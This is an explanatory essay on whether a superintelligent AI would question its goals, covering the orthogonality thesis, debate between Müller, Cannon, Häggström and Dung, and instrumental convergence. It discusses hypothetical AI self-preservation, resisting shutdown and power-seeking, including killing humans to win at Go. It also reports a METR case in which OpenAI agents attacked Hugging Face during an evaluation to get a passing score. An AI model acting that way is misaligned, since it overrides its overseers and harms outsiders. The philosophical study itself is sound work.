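GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games doesn't show whether it would ever ask if winning is worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about whether an extremely capable system would have to question its goals. The disagreement matters because a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity seems to rest on the premise that such a system wouldn't have to.

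Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from the writings of Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others:

1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any goal can go with any level of intelligence.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

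The first premise goes back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, which could do the same, until people were far behind. Müller and Cannon accepted in an online discussion of their paper that the argument might not need to claim that such a machine would definitely escape human control.

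The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples of strange goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. Müller and Cannon assume he means to exclude only paradoxical goals, such as becoming less intelligent.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that a superintelligent AI could have a goal that conflicts with human survival. To show that this is likely, proponents usually add a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that many different goals would give an AI reasons to seek power and resources.

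### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom describes superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, which is general intelligence. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which can serve any goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

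One reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence should also be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a general intelligence. Another part, such as the ability to reflect on goals, might still limit which goals the agent ends up with.

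The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn. One meaning is general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, often for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better ways to spend a life. A system that thinks far better than people should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to believe that it could keep just any goal.

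Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, including the computer it runs on. The board is its frame, the set of facts and options that it treats as relevant to its task. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess program that becomes dangerous because it infers that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it win. To infer this, it would have to consider facts and options outside this frame. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and a general intelligence should also be able to reflect on its goals.

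They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Their other illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They list 14 thoughts and say that, on the view they are criticising, it could have only the first four. These are some of them:

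| Thoughts open to AlphaGo+++ | Thoughts closed to AlphaGo+++ |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Stabbing the human would hurt, so I should avoid it |

Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can work out the first column would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals. The line between the columns seems arbitrary to them. But they allow that there may be a continuum between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that some technical design might produce a system between the two.

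### Häggström's four cases

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he is inclined to regard all intelligence as instrumental. He also considers each of the four ways Müller and Cannon mention in which a generally intelligent agent might come to act on a bizarre goal.

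Häggström argues that a superintelligent agent must be able to reflect on its goals because, by definition, it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also rules out an agent that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones, because he defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve.

The agent might be able to reflect on its goals but not do so. An intelligent agent would think about its instrumental goals (the steps towards its final goal) all the time. Häggström is much less sure how often it would think about the final goal. People seem to reflect on their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation. He thinks the answer may depend on the agent's design.

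The remaining possibility is that an agent reflects on its final goal but doesn't change it, which Häggström thinks is close to the truth. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and begins to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. In most situations, keeping its present goal will lead to more, so the AI keeps that goal.

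The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until something worthier came along. This makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser never abandons its goal, but leaves open whether the machines people build will abandon theirs.

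Häggström does allow for special cases in which the paperclip machine would give up its goal. A more powerful AI that could read the machine's code might order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The AI would threaten to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it came across if the machine refused, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeyed. The machine would then adopt the new goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

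### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also thinks the complaint about AlphaGo+++ confuses two senses in which a thought can be accessible to an agent. It is weakly accessible if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent AI could consider any thought that people can, including all 14 on the list. But extra intelligence can make a false thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

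AlphaGo+++ supposedly cannot think that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means whatever the agent is trying to maximise, this thought is false for an agent that cares only about Go. The utility would be zero, provided the killing didn't change how many games it won. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the thought may well be true, and AlphaGo+++ could work that out without caring about it.

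Much of the dispute depends on this point. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon said they interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A critic replied that agents can consider anything without being motivated by it. The critic's reading fits Bostrom's wording better, since the thesis is about goals and doesn't limit beliefs. To bribe or threaten people successfully, AlphaGo+++ would also need to know a good deal about what hurts them.

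Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes a similar reply to the idea that moral ability comes with intelligence. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers, but it might have no wish to do what they recommend. The idea still has some appeal. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, but this is weak evidence about AI because those scientists shared most of their drives with other people.

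Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply. They said that anyone who makes it has to explain whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would be dangerous. The second question seems fairly easy to answer, because an AI could be indifferent to morality and still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

### If moral truths could change an AI's goal

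Häggström admits that his defence could fail if three things are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, an AI that set out to make paperclips could be expected to give up that goal, unless objective morality happened to favour paperclips. Häggström also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

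Dung is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. The figure for internalism, roughly the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them, was 41%. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably lower, because people who believe in objective moral truths are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism.

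Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't provide much protection. An internalist can accept that a machine could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, but deny that it was making a genuine moral judgement. If Dung is right, intelligence alone may not be enough for an agent to grasp moral truths in the way that moves people to act, and the second part of the Tall Order would be in doubt.

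The Tall Order might not save humanity even if it were true. Bostrom discusses the possibility that objective morality requires maximizing pleasure. If so, a superintelligent AI would have a strong moral reason to turn all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the best outcome, though they don't advocate this view. They add that calling extinction a "risk" would make little sense if it were the best outcome.

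Defenders of the argument could instead deny that any goal is better than another, which would leave the agent nothing to reflect on. Müller and Cannon say these defenders would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own standards, and couldn't even discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that morality is objective, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

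Häggström thinks the Tall Order reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the risk of an AI catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 25% chance that the Tall Order is true and would prevent it, the risk is 7.5%. These figures are illustrative, though Häggström's own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is also around 10%.

Stuart Armstrong, who commented on a draft, pointed out possibilities between the two extremes. An AI's goal might change repeatedly before it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is right, only on what morality requires. But there might be a moderate number of stable goals, some good for people and some terrible. Müller and Cannon would then be right that reflection limits which goals an AI can end up with, but this would protect people only if developers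 gave the AI an initial goal close enough to a good one.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Häggström's paperclip machine keeps its goal because dropping it would mean fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. On their view, an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing in this way. They don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and accept that an AI might keep them for other reasons.

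This fits one common account of instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone who intends an end but not the means they think necessary can become consistent on this account by intending the means or by giving up the end. (They could also stop believing that the means are necessary, but that seems less rational.)

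In an online discussion of *A timing problem*, a critic objected with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she still has the goal when she makes that choice, and the choice will prevent the wall from becoming blue. The critic concludes that she is irrational at that moment.

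How an AI evaluates its own future matters more for predicting what it would do. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has ten days to work. At the end of the first day, it can keep its goal, switch to baking 100 cakes a day, or switch to drawing 1,000 dots a day.

| Choice | Paperclips after ten days | Total success, by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
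| Bake cakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Draw dots | 100 | 9,100 |

Häggström is right that a machine will keep its goal if it judges all ten days by the number of paperclips. A machine that judges each day by whatever goal it has that day won't mind switching to cakes, and would prefer to switch to drawing dots. Southan and colleagues don't assume that AIs will be like the second machine. But if developers build something like the first, it will normally keep its goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. Developers may well prefer the first kind, because the second might give up any difficult task for an easy one.

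### A wider frame and a different goal

Müller and Cannon treat widening the frame and revising final goals as parts of a single ability. An agent could have either without the other:

| | Keeps its final goal | Can revise its final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow frame | AlphaZero | A person who can only play chess but decides to stop |
| Wide frame | The imaginary paperclip machine | Most people, at least sometimes |

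Their example of the general shows the difference. When she gives up a battle to win the war, she widens her frame but still aims to win the war. She would be reflecting on that goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning. They also mention an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. This adult probably wanted them both to have a good time from the start, so winning was never the final goal.

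Still, their suspicion that an agent with a wider frame will also be able to question its goal is partly right. With a wide enough frame, an agent could know that it has a goal, that its developers are responsible for it and that other agents have different ones. Unlike a chess program, it would then have the information it needs to ask whether its goal is good. But it would also need a reason to ask and a standard for judging the answer, and a wider frame provides neither.

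People often question and revise their goals because those goals conflict. Someone who wants to finish a book and also wants to spend more time with her children has to decide which matters more, and may come to want different things as a result. An agent with only one final goal never faces this conflict. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has an enormous frame, yet as Müller and Cannon point out, it has no way to revise its reward function. So a wide frame doesn't logically require an agent to revise its goals, though AIXI is much weaker evidence about machines that people could build.

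Dung offers two explanations of why people seem to revise their final goals but a superintelligence might not. The first is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as hunger and the need for oxygen, which they don't revise either. This is hard to test, because whenever someone seems to change a final goal, a defender can suggest a deeper one that stayed the same. The second explanation is that human goals may depend on reasoning in a way that an AI's goals do not.

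Dung supports the second explanation by noting that developers can train an agent to become excellent at earning almost any reward. He thinks the reward function seems to determine the agent's final goal, but the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin are a counterexample. Those agents stayed skilful while pursuing the wrong goal, which is also evidence that skill need not depend on having a particular goal, at least in narrow agents. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence using almost any reward.

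People are the only clear example of agents that are very good at both widening their frame and reflecting on their goals. They show that the two abilities can occur together, not that they must. People also have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so they are little evidence of what a very different kind of mind would do.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects artificial general intelligence to have more in common with animals than with a paperclip machine. He argues that a generally intelligent agent would need its own drives, generate many of its goals as it went along and keep learning throughout its life, and that its values could change with experience. If this is right, a single fixed goal is a poor model of general intelligence, as Müller and Cannon suspect. But Minai thinks such agents would be harder to control, because they could also lose the good behaviour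 their developers had given them.

Reflection would also have to come soon enough. An AI that eventually decided that paperclips were pointless could do irreversible damage first.

### Why a chess program doesn't seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Häggström's examples are self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Keeping one's final goal is usually included too. In Russell's example, a machine that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it stops working, so nobody needs to program it to value its own survival. *Instrumental convergence*, an online explanation of the idea, adds that strategies become more alike as agents become more effective. Two very strong chess programs, for instance, are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same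 way.

To reason like Russell's machine, an agent has to know that it could be switched off, have some action that would make this less likely, and connect the two when it plans. AlphaZero can't do any of this. Its only options are legal moves and its model covers only the board, so it wouldn't find a plan to get a bigger computer no matter how long it searched or how good at chess it became.

Nothing in the experiments on squirrels suggests that they display instrumental convergence, though they might seem a better candidate because they flee from hawks and collect food. Natural selection could have produced each of these behaviours separately. To display instrumental convergence, a squirrel would have to avoid hawks because it had worked out that being killed would stop it from storing nuts.

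It is unclear how strongly the claim holds even for agents with a wide frame. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines agents with random desires and finds that instrumental rationality does bias them towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, for example, the account has to specify more likely than what.

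Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in *AI Survival Stories* that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation and may depend on an AI's circumstances. An AI would have more reason to seek power if people constantly replaced its kind with better models and frustrated most of its goals. Cappelen and colleagues also agree with a critic that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have them without destroying one another. But countries hold back partly because their rivals could damage them, and people might be unable to deter a much more powerful AI this way.

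METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to get a passing score, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. This single case suggests, but doesn't prove, that some current agents can look beyond their assigned tasks for means to an end. It doesn't reveal their final goals, if they have any. Agents that wanted a high score for its own sake might behave in the same way as agents that had only learned to complete tasks however they could. The case also doesn't show that the agents were incapable of questioning what they were doing if something had prompted them to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that its data were incomplete and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents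 that were often unreliable.

### Harm without general intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. They also accept that this might amount to a catastrophic risk, a category that also includes enormous and lasting harm short of extinction. They add that their criticism could be mistaken, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

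The damage a narrow system can do depends heavily on what it controls. A program that operates the valves in a chemical plant, with the single goal of maximising output, might release a poisonous gas because this speeds up production. It could do this without any information that people exist or that they could switch it off. Since it wouldn't resist, the operators could stop it if they noticed the problem in time.

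Other systems might have a wide frame in a few areas and a narrow one elsewhere. Dung thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity even if it surpassed people only in some strategically important domains. For example, it might be superb at hacking and persuasion but no better than people at most other things. Müller and Cannon's objection has less force against such an AI. It wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so nobody could infer from that definition that it reasons well about ethics.
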